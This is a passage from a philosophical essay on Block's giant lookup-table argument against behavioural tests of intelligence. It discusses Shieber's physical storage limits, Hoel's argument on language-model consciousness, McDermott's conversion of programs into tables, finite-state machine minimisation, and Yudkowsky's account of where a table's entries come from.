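The results barely change because each extra second of speech multiplies the required storage by about 104,000. A universe ten times older would have a thousand times the volume, which would add 0.6 of a second to the longest conversation that fits. Leaving half of all possible conversations out of the table would add 0.06 of a second. Shieber mistakenly uses $1.616 \times 10^{35}$ as the number of Planck lengths in a metre, when the correct figure is about $6.2 \times 10^{34}$. This makes the storage density about 18 times too high, but correcting it takes only a quarter of a second off the first result.

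The formula assumes that the table has to anticipate speech throughout the test, and this assumption does make a noticeable difference. If the judge talks for only half the time, and the key needn't include the machine's own sentences, the 36.6 seconds of judge's speech could be spread over a conversation of about 73 seconds. The conversation could last longer still if the machine talked for more of the time and the judge didn't interrupt.

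In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post about his paper, Shieber describes the limit as "no more than a few seconds" and says he assumes only the laws of physics. This is slightly overstated, because the physical limits give 18 seconds or more, and the figure of a few seconds depends on an ordinary storage density and a sphere one mile in radius. But either limit is too short for anything worth calling a Turing test, which is all Shieber needs to show.

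### From a passed test to a limit on storage

A short limit doesn't by itself show that a machine that has passed a test isn't a table, because the machine might have memorised only the conversations it was going to have. The space needed to store replies to a known list of questions grows only in proportion to the list, so they are easy to store. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, addresses this by examining what a random sample of conversations reveals about the rest.

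He compares testing to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three quarters of a large number of darts land on red, almost certainly more than half of the board is red. Similarly, suppose a machine replies sensibly in at least three quarters of $n$ randomly chosen conversations. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of this result would be below $e^{-n/16}$. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. A machine that passes therefore almost certainly has a general capacity to reply sensibly, and the limit on storage means it can't have this capacity by memorisation.

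The argument depends on the judge choosing questions that the machine's builders couldn't predict. A judge could instead keep to a line of questioning that they know the program can handle. Shieber compares such a conversation to a "cooked demo", which looks convincing to an onlooker but isn't evidence of a general capacity. A fixed set of test questions has the same weakness if the answers could have been stored beforehand.

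Shieber proposes adding a condition to the behavioural criterion that the system must reply sensibly without using storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had rejected a similar amendment, in his reply to Objection 8, because it conceded his own view. Shieber accepts that the condition is about the system's internal workings, but argues that behaviour can establish that a system meets it. This seems a good answer, because we can know without opening a machine that it is smaller than the universe, and so too small to store the table for a long conversation.

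Block's other reply is harder to dismiss. He imagines a computer that tracks every elementary particle in someone's body and works out how their fingers will move on the keyboard. It would solve the same equations over and over, so an hour of conversation would need no more apparatus than a minute. Block thinks this computer would behave like the person without being intelligent. Many people will disagree, and Block later told Shieber that a similar passage, about simulating a person's psychology, went too far. But the example shows that ruling out tables doesn't prove that everything left is intelligent. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and accepts that another argument against the test might work.

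The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further. He thought the only seriously conceivable way to hold an unrestricted conversation in real time is to work out what the inputs mean and compose replies on the spot. He agreed that a person whose behaviour turned out to come from a giant table would be an elaborate phony, but he didn't regard a table bigger than the visible universe, searched at trillions of times the speed of light, as a serious possibility.

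### Block's reply about size

Block's Objection 6 is that combinatorial explosion makes the machine impossible. He answers that it only needs to be logically possible. The claim he is attacking, that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, seems to be about a concept, since it is hard to see what experiment could support it. It therefore has to hold even in cases that the laws of nature forbid.

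A behaviourist might say instead that the definition is a background principle for psychology, to be judged by the success of the theories built on it. Block replies that nobody has given any reason to expect success. He adds that any law of nature his machine breaks is a law of physics, about how much information fits in a space or how fast it travels. Human psychology might be the same in a world where gravity followed a different law, and so people like us might also live in a world with unlimited storage. The definition would be false there, so it can't be a law of human psychology. This argument is less convincing than his main answer. Limited storage is presumably part of the reason brains work things out instead of remembering every answer, so it isn't obvious that psychology could stay the same without the limits.

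Block also argues that physics might permit the machine. He suggests that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head, with electron-sized creatures doing the recording. Shieber answers with the holographic principle, a result from research on quantum gravity that limits the information in a region by its surface area, however finely matter divides. By this principle, the universe can hold about $10^{120}$ bits. Shieber adds that even if his original estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, a test of about 800 words would still expose a table.

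Block's remaining suggestions are ways to shrink the machine. The test could use Basic English, although Yudkowsky's figure of nearly $10^{586}$ is already based on it. The machine could also imitate someone who gets bored, misreads questions or rambles on whatever the judge says, and it could combine a small set of trees with tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott objects that a machine with such tricks is no longer just a lookup table. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A complete table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer can avoid this by storing the name in memory and inserting it when the judge asks, but the machine then does more than look up a reply. According to McDermott, nobody has realistically proposed how to shrink the tree significantly without doing serious research in AI and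 computational linguistics. Block concedes that tricks only postpone the explosion, since the point of his machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence".

### Which claims survive

Block refutes the sufficiency claim, that anything which responds intelligently in every situation is intelligent. The size of a counterexample to a definition is irrelevant, and Shieber grants that Block is right in principle.

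The necessity claim, that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure, is ambiguous. If "requires" means that the behaviour is inconceivable without the structure, a conceivable table refutes the claim, as before. If it means that no physical system could behave that way without the structure, a table that can't physically exist is not a counterexample, and Dennett and Shieber are right to set it aside. But they haven't shown that the claim is true in this sense, because the size of a complete table doesn't rule out other systems that aren't agents, such as a large collection of special-purpose tricks.

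Dennett and Shieber most clearly succeed in defending the probability claim, that agent-like behaviour makes agent-like structure likely. When a task is long and varied, no real process can produce a complete table, so complete tables don't weaken this claim. They can weaken it when the task is small. The table for the fourteen-row task fits on a page, and one for a game with a few thousand positions would be easy to store. Good behaviour therefore becomes stronger evidence of agent-like structure, at least against the hypothesis of a complete table, as the number of situations a system can handle grows beyond what it could have stored.

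### Hoel's substitutes for language models

The same dispute came up in an argument about whether language models are conscious. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) uses a lookup table as a substitute that gives the same outputs as a language model, and asks what a scientific theory of consciousness could imply about both. He does not claim that language models are lookup tables.

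Hoel describes testing such a theory as a comparison. The theory makes a *prediction* about a system's experience from its internal workings, such as how information flows between its parts. The experimenter separately makes an *inference* from the system's behaviour, for example from its reports. If the two keep disagreeing, the theory is false. His argument then goes as follows:

1. Replace the system with another that has the same inputs and outputs but different internal workings. The inference stays the same, because it depends only on behaviour.
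2. If the theory's predictions change across the board, they no longer match the inferences, and the theory is false. Hoel calls this falsification a priori, since nobody has to run an experiment.
3. If the predictions can never change under such a replacement, they depend only on behaviour, as the inferences do. Nothing could then falsify the theory, and Hoel calls it trivial. His example is the theory that anything that acts conscious is conscious.
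4. A lookup table has no internal dynamics or flow of information for a theory to use. Any theory that calls it conscious must be relying on its inputs and outputs alone, so the theory is trivial.
5. A language model with fixed weights has the same inputs and outputs, to any desired accuracy, as some neural network with a single hidden layer. That network in turn has the same inputs and outputs as some lookup table.
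6. A theory that calls the model conscious but not the table is false by step 2. A theory that calls both conscious is trivial by step 4.

So such a model can't be conscious under any falsifiable, non-trivial theory. Hoel assumes that consciousness has a theory of this kind, and concludes that these models are not conscious.

Hoel gives several reasons why the argument might not rule out human consciousness too. One is that the substitutes for a language model are "constructible" by chaining known methods, while nobody knows whether a human brain has a well-defined substitute. The reason he develops furthest is that people keep learning. A fixed table always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't replace a system that changes with experience. A theory based on continual learning could therefore escape both halves of the dilemma.

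The Substack writer julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* (2026), objects to the word "constructible". He begins with a case where the substitution works. A chip can multiply single digits by reading one of 100 stored answers, or it can shift and add its way to the product. Both chips fit in a pocket calculator, and anyone can check that they give the same outputs. julianrdcosta argues that Hoel relies on intuitions from cases like this one, and that they don't carry over to a language model:

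1. A table considered as a mathematical object has no behaviour. Only a physical device that contains the table can take inputs and return outputs.
2. By Hoel's own account, inferences about consciousness are empirical, so they need a device that somebody can observe.
3. Pythia-12b, a fairly small open model, takes up about 40 gigabytes. It has a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and accepts inputs of up to 2,048. A table with its output for every full-length input would take about $1.8 \times 10^{9641}$ bytes.
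4. Nobody can build that device, so there is no inference about it to hold fixed and nothing for a theory's prediction to contradict.
5. If Hoel replies that the outputs would match by construction, whether or not anyone builds the table, then one can imagine an equally unbuildable table for a human being.

Pythia's table would be far too large even for Shieber's universe. At one bit per possible input, a store of $4.9 \times 10^{183}$ bits could cover all inputs of 39 tokens, but not of 40.

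julianrdcosta also draws a positive conclusion. Anyone who sees a system behave like a modern language model can infer that it has non-trivial internal structure, because the table version wouldn't fit in the galaxy. This is the same reasoning as Shieber's, and it is sound. It doesn't support the title of the post, however. Having non-trivial structure is a long way from being conscious, and a weather simulation has plenty of the first.

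In a comment below the post, Hoel replied that his paper never required the substitutes to be physically buildable. He compared the objection to defending general relativity by saying that a machine that would refute it is too big to build. He added that the table is only the last in a chain of substitutes, and that the argument could instead use the single-layer network or the shortest program that computes the same outputs.

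The shortest program is a better alternative to the table than the single-layer network is. A theorem guarantees that a wide enough network exists, but Hoel's method of turning a table into one uses a hidden unit for every possible input, so the network is as impossible to build as the table. The shortest program is no longer than the model's own code, so size is no objection to it. But it lacks the table's main advantage, that everyone can see there is nothing inside. Nobody knows what the shortest program for a language model looks like, so we can't say it lacks the features a theory of consciousness might require.

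Hoel is right that a general theory has implications for systems nobody can build. A theory that says every system with a certain feature is conscious can be wrong about an imaginary system, just as a definition of intelligence can. julianrdcosta's fifth step is more damaging to Hoel's argument, which needs a difference between models and people. If unbuildable substitutes count, the difference can't be that only the model's table can be built in practice, because neither table can be.

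The remaining condition is continual learning. A table whose keys are conversation histories can respond differently when the judge repeats a remark. Hoel says such tables are not true substitutes, because their input has expanded to include the history. But if the machine keeps the history, as in Block's example, the judge types exactly what they would type to a person. Hoel could answer that a machine with a changing internal record is a learner, which his definitions seem to allow. A lookup table can then satisfy the condition that was supposed to separate people from tables.

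Holding the inference fixed is also a problem, whether or not anyone could build the table. People treat sensible conversation as a sign of a mind because, as far as they know, the things that converse sensibly have minds. Shieber's calculation helps explain why they don't need to worry about a giant table being an exception. But in a world where such tables could exist, someone who knew they were talking to one would have good reason to stop making the inference. The experimenter would then no longer infer consciousness from the table's replies, so the mismatch in Hoel's second step would disappear.

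## Why the picture of a table misleads intuition

Block's argument depends on readers agreeing, from little more than a description, that his machine isn't intelligent. Dennett calls a story that persuades in this way an *intuition pump*. In the video *Daniel Dennett: An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he compares such stories to Aesop's fables and calls them "persuasion machines". He first used the term in a reply to Searle's Chinese room, but not as an insult. In *Intuition Pumps*, a chapter published by Edge, he says they are fine when people use them correctly, as long as nobody mistakes a story for an argument.

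The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested testing such stories by "turning all the knobs", which means changing details and checking whether the verdict stays the same. If the verdict depends on a detail that ought to be irrelevant, the audience was probably not thinking clearly about that detail. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, read Dennett as treating intuitions as practical but fallible guides. On this reading, a well-made story can be useful even when its verdict turns out to be dubious, because the doubt points to what needs more thought. The lookup table has at least three knobs worth turning: its size, the part of it we look at, and the sharp line we draw between a table and a program.

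### Size

Anyone asked to imagine a lookup table will probably think of one they have used, such as a times table or a price list. A times table doesn't give any product it doesn't list, which is part of why nobody credits it with understanding multiplication. A giant table has no such gaps during the period it covers, so that reason doesn't apply to it.

Hofstadter similarly complained that Searle's phrase "bits of paper", in the Chinese room argument, led readers to underestimate the size of the program by many orders of magnitude. McDermott suspects that people make a similar mistake with lookup tables. Every further exchange in a conversation multiplies the size of a complete table, but people have seen a simple chatbot, know how trivial it is, and vaguely suppose that one ten times longer would survive an interview ten times longer.

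However, making the table larger doesn't overturn the verdict that it isn't intelligent. Block's preferred reason for that verdict was that the processing is too elementary, and the procedure for finding a row is just as elementary in a table too big to fit in the universe.

### The clerk and the rows

Descriptions of the table usually focus on how it retrieves answers. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that they pick out one part of a computer, imagine a person doing that part's job, and then attribute the person's ignorance to the whole system.

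He points out that ordinary programs would fail the same test. A Java program runs on a simulated computer, which selects each step by looking up coded instructions in what amounts to a table. The machine underneath looks up its own instructions in the same way. We don't normally judge what a chess program can do by whether its instruction-fetching routine can play chess.

McDermott also compares two memories the system might have, one of being asked three arithmetic problems and one of looking up the answers. If the table imitates Aunt Bertha, the system could have only the first memory, because she wouldn't remember consulting a table. Similarly, people don't remember sending signals from the hippocampus to the frontal lobe.

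This is a good reason to stop thinking about the clerk. But Block's claim was about the processing in the whole machine, and counting the rows adds an immense amount of stored text but no processing. A library doesn't begin to think when we consider the books instead of the librarian. Anyone arguing that the table thinks would have to show that its rows together perform some of the functions of a mind's internal states.

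### From fourteen rows to three states

The task of repeating the first observation is small enough to check this by hand. Over three steps, its table has 14 rows, and including the empty history (before any observation arrives) makes 15 histories. Two histories can be merged if the correct actions from then on are the same, whatever observations come next. Suppose for now that the task never ends, so there is always a next observation.

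- **00 and 01.** If the next observation is 0, the relevant rows are 000 and 010, and both list action 0. If it is 1, the rows are 001 and 011, which also list 0. No later observation will ever separate the two histories, so they merge.
- **01 and 11.** These end in the same observation, but if a 0 comes next, row 010 lists action 0 and row 110 lists action 1. They stay apart.
- **The empty history and 0.** If a 1 comes next, row 1 lists action 1 and row 01 lists action 0. They stay apart too, and the empty history differs from 1 in the same way.

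Carrying on like this leaves three groups: the seven histories that begin with 0, the seven that begin with 1, and the empty history on its own. Each group becomes a *state* of a small machine:

| Current state | If 0 arrives | If 1 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing seen yet | Output 0, move to "first saw 0" | Output 1, move to "first saw 1" |
| First saw 0 | Output 0, stay | Output 0, stay |
| First saw 1 | Output 1, stay | Output 1, stay |

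On the stream 1, 0, 0, the machine outputs 1 and moves to the state "first saw 1", then stays there and outputs 1 twice more. The original table lists the same actions for the input histories 1, 10 and 100.

The machine has a memory, which the table's rows did not seem to contain, but it is also a lookup table with six entries. Its key is the current state and the latest observation instead of the whole history. Levesque's four books for adding numbers lie on a similar continuum, from one enormous lookup to hundreds of tiny ones. Somewhere along it people start saying "program" instead of "table", but nothing special happens at that point.

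### The general principle

Computer scientists call this kind of device a finite-state machine. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) defines a Mealy machine, the version with outputs, by a set of states, a starting state, a rule for the next state and a rule for the output. Two states are equivalent if they lead to the same outputs for every sequence of later inputs. A machine is *minimal* if no two of its states are equivalent.

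*An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) explains the idea using machines that only accept or reject strings of letters. In its example, the strings *bab* and *abb* lead to different states, but the machine gives the same answer for both whatever letters follow, so it doesn't need separate states for them. Grouping all such strings together, with one state per group, produces the smallest machine that accepts the same strings. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that this smallest machine is unique, apart from the names of its states, and that it is finite exactly when the number of groups is finite.

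The three-state machine is therefore the smallest that can perform the toy task indefinitely. A machine with only two states would have to use one state for two of the three groups. It would then give both groups the same output for every continuation, and for some continuation that output would be wrong for one of them.

Merging shrinks a table only if the table has a pattern. Suppose somebody fills in the rows by tossing coins. Two histories with three steps to go have 14 later rows each, and the histories can merge only if all 14 pairs match. The chance of that is 1 in $2^{14}$, or 1 in 16,384. So in a long random table, almost every history stays separate until close to the end.

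In the toy table, the distinction an agent would have to remember is implicit in how the actions are arranged, but no part of the table represents it. A retrieval system records the first observation because it needs the whole history to find the row, though it treats that digit the same as every other.

The two devices respond differently to edits. If one entry in the machine is changed so that it outputs 1 when it is in "first saw 0" and a 1 arrives, the actions for 01, 001 and 011 all change over three steps. In the table, the same change requires editing those three rows separately, because changing one doesn't affect the other thirteen. The machine's operation depends on the distinction, while in the table it is only a pattern that an observer can find by comparing rows.

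The merging also yields only a memory. It shows which situations a policy has to tell apart, but not whether anything predicts outcomes or compares plans. Even if a sophisticated planner had produced the table, the merged machine would have only states and transitions, with no visible planning.

### What changes when the table stops

A real table ends at a fixed step, which complicates the merging. The toy table has no rows after 000, so nothing in it prevents 000 from merging with 00 or with 10, even though 00 and 10 can't merge with each other. *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (2021) makes the same point about incomplete machines in general, where a state can be compatible with two others that are incompatible with each other.

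For this situation, Păun (2007), in *On the Hopcroft's minimization algorithm*, compares two histories only on continuations that keep both within the length limit. The toy task still needs three states under this rule, because the empty history, 0 and 1 all conflict with one another. If the machine must also refuse a fourth observation, it has to count steps too and needs six states. For a task of 20 steps it would need 40, while a machine that may do anything after the last step would still need only three.

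Câmpeanu (2014), in *Simplifying Nondeterministic Finite Cover Automata*, gives a larger example. The machine has to accept strings of *a*'s and *b*'s up to five letters long whose third letter from the end is *a*. A complete table of the inputs up to that length has 62 rows. The smallest machine that accepts only those strings and rejects all longer ones has 15 states. If its answers on longer strings don't matter, 8 states are enough.

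Câmpeanu and Păun (2003) point out in *Counting the number of minimal DFCA obtained by merging states* that, with a length limit, the smallest machine is generally not unique. We can see why by cutting the toy task's table down to two steps. The machine described above matches all six remaining rows, but so does another three-state machine that returns to its starting state after every second observation and so repeats the first observation of each pair. On the stream 1, 0, 0, the original machine outputs 1, 1, 1 and the other outputs 1, 1, 0. The two-step table fits a lasting memory and one that resets equally well, so anyone who infers a memory from a finite table is partly guessing how the table would continue.

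Finding the pattern can also be hard. *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022) reports that a machine can be minimised efficiently when all its outputs are specified, but that the general problem is NP-complete when some are left open, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A length limit alone causes less difficulty, since Câmpeanu reports that ordinary deterministic machines can be minimised about as efficiently with a limit as without one. But even an efficient method has to read the table first, which makes it unusable on a giant table.

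### McDermott's argument from the other direction

Merging turns a table into a program with internal states. McDermott does the reverse, turning a program that models a mind into a table.

McDermott begins with the tree-searching version of Block's machine. The tree is a finite-state machine in which no state ever repeats. But any computer that runs for an hour passes through a finite number of states, and one that modelled Aunt Bertha's mind would almost certainly never repeat a state either, so its possible behaviour over the hour would form the same sort of tree. By McDermott's figures, about 7 kilobytes is enough to record which node of this enormous tree a conversation has reached. The hard part is working out the next node, and the tree doesn't specify how to do that. A program might use stored facts about Aunt Bertha's husband, or the weights of a neural network.

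This shows that the tree could describe a thinking program, but Block can reply that he meant a machine that *really does* just look things up. McDermott's main argument is about that machine. He sets three ground rules:

1. The table must be exhaustive, with no clever tricks to shrink it.
2. It must not come from sentient beings acting out every possible conversation, because the judge would then be talking to those beings after a delay.
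3. It must remain an open possibility that some computer program correctly models human psychology, perhaps with the exception of conscious experience.

McDermott defends the last rule by saying that there is nothing to argue about without it. If no program could model a mind, every program that passed Turing's test would lack one, and nobody would need the lookup table to prove it.

Now suppose that such a model of Aunt Bertha exists. It has a store of beliefs, and it runs in a loop. It reads the judge's remark, works out a reply from the remark and the beliefs, updates the beliefs and starts again. McDermott turns it into a table by mechanical steps, most of them extensions of things compilers already do to make programs run faster:

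1. Add a count of the time remaining, so that the loop has to end within the hour.
2. Where the program reads the first remark, insert a separate branch for every remark the judge could type.
3. Within each branch, the remark and the starting beliefs are now both known. Run the reasoning in advance, and replace it with the fixed reply and the updated beliefs that it produces. If the program needs random numbers, draw them in advance too.
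4. Do the same for the next remark within every branch, and continue until the time runs out in all of them.
5. Rearrange the nested branches into a flat list, in which each item tests for one complete sequence of remarks and gives one reply.

The flat list is a lookup table. At the start, the model stored the fact that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb. By the end, "Herb" appears in a vast number of replies, and the stored fact is gone because the program no longer needs it.

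The same procedure works on the three-state machine, whose only belief is a record of its first observation. Branching on both possible observations at each of three steps gives the original 14 rows, none of which lists the machine's state.

McDermott then asks at what point the program stops being intelligent. Its behaviour never changes, the steps are mechanical, and none of them seems to remove a mind. He concludes that we can't assume the table lacks mental states. He thinks the table has them if the original model does.

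### What a transformation can destroy

The best objection is that McDermott's steps preserve behaviour, which the two sides don't disagree about. He calls a transformation "meaning-preserving" in the compiler writer's sense, meaning that the new program gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Such a transformation could turn a sorting program into a list of ready-sorted answers, which would no longer do any sorting. If having a mind or being an agent depends on internal structure, a step that keeps every output may still remove the mind or the agency.

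McDermott's question about where the intelligence goes also has a reasonable answer. After one round of the procedure, the program gives a stored reply to the judge's first remark and then runs the full model on the second, with the appropriate beliefs in place. After ten rounds, the first ten replies are stored and the model handles the rest. The model does less and less of the work *during the conversation*, and by the end it does none. The loss is gradual, so there is no single step to point to, but a man who loses his hair one strand at a time still ends up bald. (Whether the reasoning done in advance should count in the table's favour is a question about where the entries come from.)

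McDermott anticipates a version of this worry, that the transformed program has lost its thoughts and kept only dispositions to behave. The standard objection to defining beliefs as dispositions is that nobody could finish the definition, because the list of relevant behaviours kept referring to other mental states. He replies that there are only finitely many possible hour-long conversations, so the list here does end. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that a disposition is the same thing as the internal state that used to produce it.

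He can also point out that every row of the table corresponds to a state of the original model, the one it would have been in after that conversation. But the table and the model still differ, as before, in how they can be edited. To make the model believe that her husband is called Bert, somebody changes one stored fact, and every later reply that depends on his name changes too. In the table they would have to find and rewrite an astronomical number of replies. Some philosophers will say that a belief must be something that one such change can alter, and others will say that the right replies are enough. McDermott's transformation can't settle that disagreement, because both sides can accept every step of it.

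The answer is clearer for agency in Altair's sense, which requires parts that model the world, plan and represent values. The original program might have all three, but the finished table has none. Most people reject the table because looking things up seems trivial, and McDermott is still right that this alone doesn't prove that the system has no mental states. That is roughly his stated conclusion, which is only that we can't dismiss the possibility out of hand.

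### The defence of extreme cases

Dennett distrusts thought experiments that break the laws of nature, and his rule of thumb is that thought experiments become less useful the further they depart from reality. An obvious objection is that physicists routinely depart from reality too. Galileo learned more about motion by ignoring friction, although no real surface is free of it.

The lookup table is an extreme case that helps separate intelligence from the behaviour we take as a sign of it. An ordinary chatbot differs from a person in both its behaviour and its internal workings, so it is hard to tell which difference makes us deny that it thinks. The table keeps the behaviour the same and removes nearly all the internal workings, so we can consider the workings alone. Mitchell Porter (1997), in the mailing-list post *Re: PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table*, compares judging intelligence by behaviour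 to testing for heat with a thermometer. Rising mercury is good evidence that a liquid is hot, but being hot is not the same as making mercury rise, and other things can make it rise. He thinks the table is a problem only for people who treat the Turing test as a definition of intelligence, not for those who treat passing it as a likely sign.

The comparison with friction is weaker in another way. A physicist can polish a surface and watch the results get closer to the frictionless prediction. But removing structure from a conversational program while keeping its behaviour the same takes it further from anything that could exist, because the number of rows grows enormously. The table therefore changes both structure and size. This doesn't matter when the thought experiment is aimed at a definition, but it does when it is aimed at the probability claim, because storage limits are a large part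 of the reason real systems don't work by pure lookup.

Small tables largely avoid this problem. The 14-row table and the six-entry machine are similar in size and produce the same actions over three steps. Anyone can edit an entry in each and see how differently they respond, without relying on intuitions about minds. But nobody is tempted to call either of them intelligent, so the comparison can make the difference in structure precise without settling whether a mind needs the machine's structure.

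## Where the entries come from

In McDermott's method for turning a program into a table, someone runs the program's reasoning in advance and stores the results. This suggests a reply to Block that doesn't depend on the table's size. The table does no thinking during the conversation, but whatever worked out its entries did the thinking earlier. On this view, anyone looking for the mind has to examine how the entries were produced, not only the table.

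The reply is older than its best-known version. McDermott quotes the philosopher Richard Purtill, who asked in 1971 where a computer's answers in Turing's game would come from. If a programmer wrote them out and stored them, Purtill argued, the interrogator is only choosing between two sets of human answers, one of which arrives through a computer. In February 1997 Yudkowsky claimed on a mailing list that a big enough table could match any mind's inputs and outputs without having a mind. Hal Finney (1997), in *PHIL/AI*, answered that we aren't really conversing with the table, which is a "conduit" to whatever person or program created it. Max More (1997), president of the futurist Extropy Institute, wrote the next day that Finney's answer put the example to rest.

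McDermott reaches a similar conclusion in stages. First, an actor types Aunt Bertha's replies as the judge's remarks come in. Anyone who entered this as a computer program would be cheating. Next, about $10^{367}$ actors, one for each remark the judge could type, record their replies before the judge types anything. The judge then receives the recording that matches the remark. With $10^{734}$ actors, the recordings can stay two remarks ahead, and with about $10^{17,500}$, the actors can record the whole tree before the conversation starts. The judge is still hearing from actors, only after a longer delay, and McDermott sees no credible point at which the delay becomes too long for that to be true.

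This is why he rules out tables made by acting out the conversations. But that rule seems to exclude his own table too. He says the steps that turn a model of Aunt Bertha into a table are mindless, yet one of them runs the model's reasoning on every remark the judge could make. If the model has mental states, as he supposes, those runs act out the conversations just as people would.

### Four ways to get a table

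*GAZP vs. GLUT* works through the reply in the most detail. Yudkowsky is writing about philosophical zombies, beings that behave exactly like people but aren't conscious. A body controlled by a giant lookup table seems to be one, because it talks about its inner experience and writes philosophy papers about consciousness, though its skull contains only stored replies and a way to retrieve them.

Yudkowsky looks for the source of a table's entries with a game he calls Follow-The-Improbability. He adapts it from a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father, in which they traced a wind-up toy's energy back through its spring, and the food of the boy who wound it, to the sun. Yudkowsky traces improbability instead. A belief that there is a chocolate cake in the asteroid belt is almost certainly wrong unless evidence led to it. Similarly, nearly all possible tables contain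 gibberish, so a table that holds a particular person's replies needs an explanation.

The obvious explanation is that somebody took a specification of a person's brain, ran it on every possible input and stored the outputs. In that case a conscious process wrote the papers. Yudkowsky says the table is no more a zombie than a cellphone, which can also talk about consciousness because there is a person on the other end. The comparison is better than it looks. Block objected to a similar one, with a two-way radio, that his programmers never hear the judge's question. Here, one of the runs did receive exactly the words the judge would later type. (Yudkowsky notes in passing that this procedure would create an unimaginable number of people, most of them driven mad by inputs that made no sense.)

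Suppose instead that a quantum device generates tables at random. Yudkowsky compares this to a huge bin of every possible table, from which something has to pick the right one. Filling the bin requires no knowledge of people, so the improbability must come from the choice. If the choosing mechanism finds a humanlike table by design, he thinks it is probably conscious, and the table is connected to a human, though two steps removed. One could avoid this by giving the mechanism a stored copy of the right table to compare against, but then one has to explain where the copy came from.

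The philosopher can insist that no such mechanism exists and that somebody pulls out the right table by pure luck. Yudkowsky answers that the improbability now comes from the philosopher's own specification. A conscious person has picked out this table for us to imagine, and our minds fill in its answers.

This is the weakest of his answers, because describing a table is much easier than working out its entries. McDermott points out that one possible table answers any mathematical conjecture of interest with a proof or a counterexample. Anybody can stipulate that table in a sentence without knowing any of the proofs. So the philosopher's choice explains why we are discussing one table rather than another, but it doesn't identify anyone who did the thinking that the replies appear to show.

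Finally, Yudkowsky asks what would follow if somebody pulled the right table from the bin by chance. He thinks it wouldn't be conscious, since there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. He therefore grants that a chance table is a counterexample to any behavioural definition of consciousness.

### Fourteen bits

The toy task of repeating the first observation for three steps is small enough to do this accounting exactly. Of the $2^{14}$ = 16,384 ways to fill in its 14 rows, only one is right throughout. Someone who fills in the rows by tossing a coin has a 1 in 16,384 chance of producing it. Picking one option out of 16,384 equally likely ones takes

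$$\log_2 16{,}384 = 14 \text{ bits}$$

of information, one for each row. Unless the tosses were lucky, those bits came from somewhere.

Here are three ways to get the right table:

| Method | Average effort |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin for all 14 rows, and start again if any row is wrong | 16,384 attempts, or 229,376 tosses |
| Toss a coin for each row, and redo only the rows that are wrong | 28 tosses |
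| Apply the rule "repeat the first observation" to each row | 14 applications of the rule |

Coin tosses supply only candidate entries, and the information comes from whatever rejects the wrong ones. That filter could be something unintelligent, such as an environment in which devices with a wrong row break down. Keeping the rows that are already right cuts the number of tosses needed from 229,376 to 28, so a mindless filter can quickly produce a table that would be very unlikely to come from a single draw.

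The short rule supplies all 14 bits. Over 20 steps the table has 2,097,150 rows, so it takes 2,097,150 bits to pick out the right table, but the same rule still supplies them all. The number of bits measures how unlikely someone would be to produce the table by tossing coins, which is a poor guide to how much thought went into it.

Randomising a different object shows how much this assumption matters. The three-state machine for this task has six entries, each giving one of two outputs and one of three next states. With the starting state fixed, there are $6^6$ = 46,656 such machines. Exactly two of them repeat the first observation, and they differ only in which state stores a 0 and which stores a 1. A machine with random entries therefore has a 1 in 23,328 chance of doing the task, or about 14.5 bits. For three steps, these odds are slightly worse than a random table's. For 20 steps they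 are unchanged, while a random table's chance falls to 1 in $2^{2{,}097{,}150}$.

Unless it arises by luck, a good table needs a source, but the source can be very simple. The rule for the toy task needs one bit of memory and no planning. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for Aunt Bertha's side of a conversation, and the simplest one may be a full model of her psychology. If so, tracing her table's entries back to their source would lead to something like a mind. But this depends on how complicated conversation is, which we can't determine by counting bits.

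### Same rows, different histories

Someone could fill in one copy of the 14-row table by applying the rule and another by tossing coins, and by luck the two could match entry for entry. Any property that depends only on a table's current structure must then belong to both copies or to neither.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky says that a table computed from a brain is not a zombie, but that an identical table drawn by chance is not conscious. A commenter objects, asking whether consciousness is supposed to depend on how something was made. On the most charitable reading, which the commenter also considers, neither table is conscious and only one of them has a conscious cause. Yudkowsky's text mostly supports this reading. He writes that the consciousness isn't in the randomly drawn table, and that nobody thinks a cellphone is conscious either.

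On this reading, though, he and Finney concede Block's main point, that the table behaves intelligently without being intelligent. Block himself said that the intelligence on display belonged to the programmers. He and Finney are defending a different claim, that a good conversation is strong evidence of a mind somewhere in its history. That isn't enough to establish whether the device itself has a mind.

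Another commenter asks why the same argument doesn't apply to any AI, so that the real mind would always be in the process that built it. Block answered a similar objection about programmers by saying that a general ability to solve problems belongs to the machine that has it. McDermott gives the example of a program that plays a game much better than the person who wrote it. When the program finds that it can force a win, it has found something nobody who built it had thought of. But whatever filled in a table's entries had already worked out each reply.

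Studying a table cannot always reveal what program produced it. *Re: Implementation* (1999), a message signed "Hal" (probably Finney again), reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought a giant table contains so much information that one could deduce the details of the conscious program that produced it. He concluded that the table was just as conscious as the program. Hal questions whether this would always work, because a program might have private thoughts that no conversation would make it reveal, just as some people keep a secret all their lives. In the toy task, a program that remembers only its first observation produces the same 14 rows as one that also remembers the second but never uses it, so the rows cannot show which program produced them. They also cannot reveal a goal that a program never acted on in the situations the table covers.

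### Garrabrant's conjecture and the digger wasp

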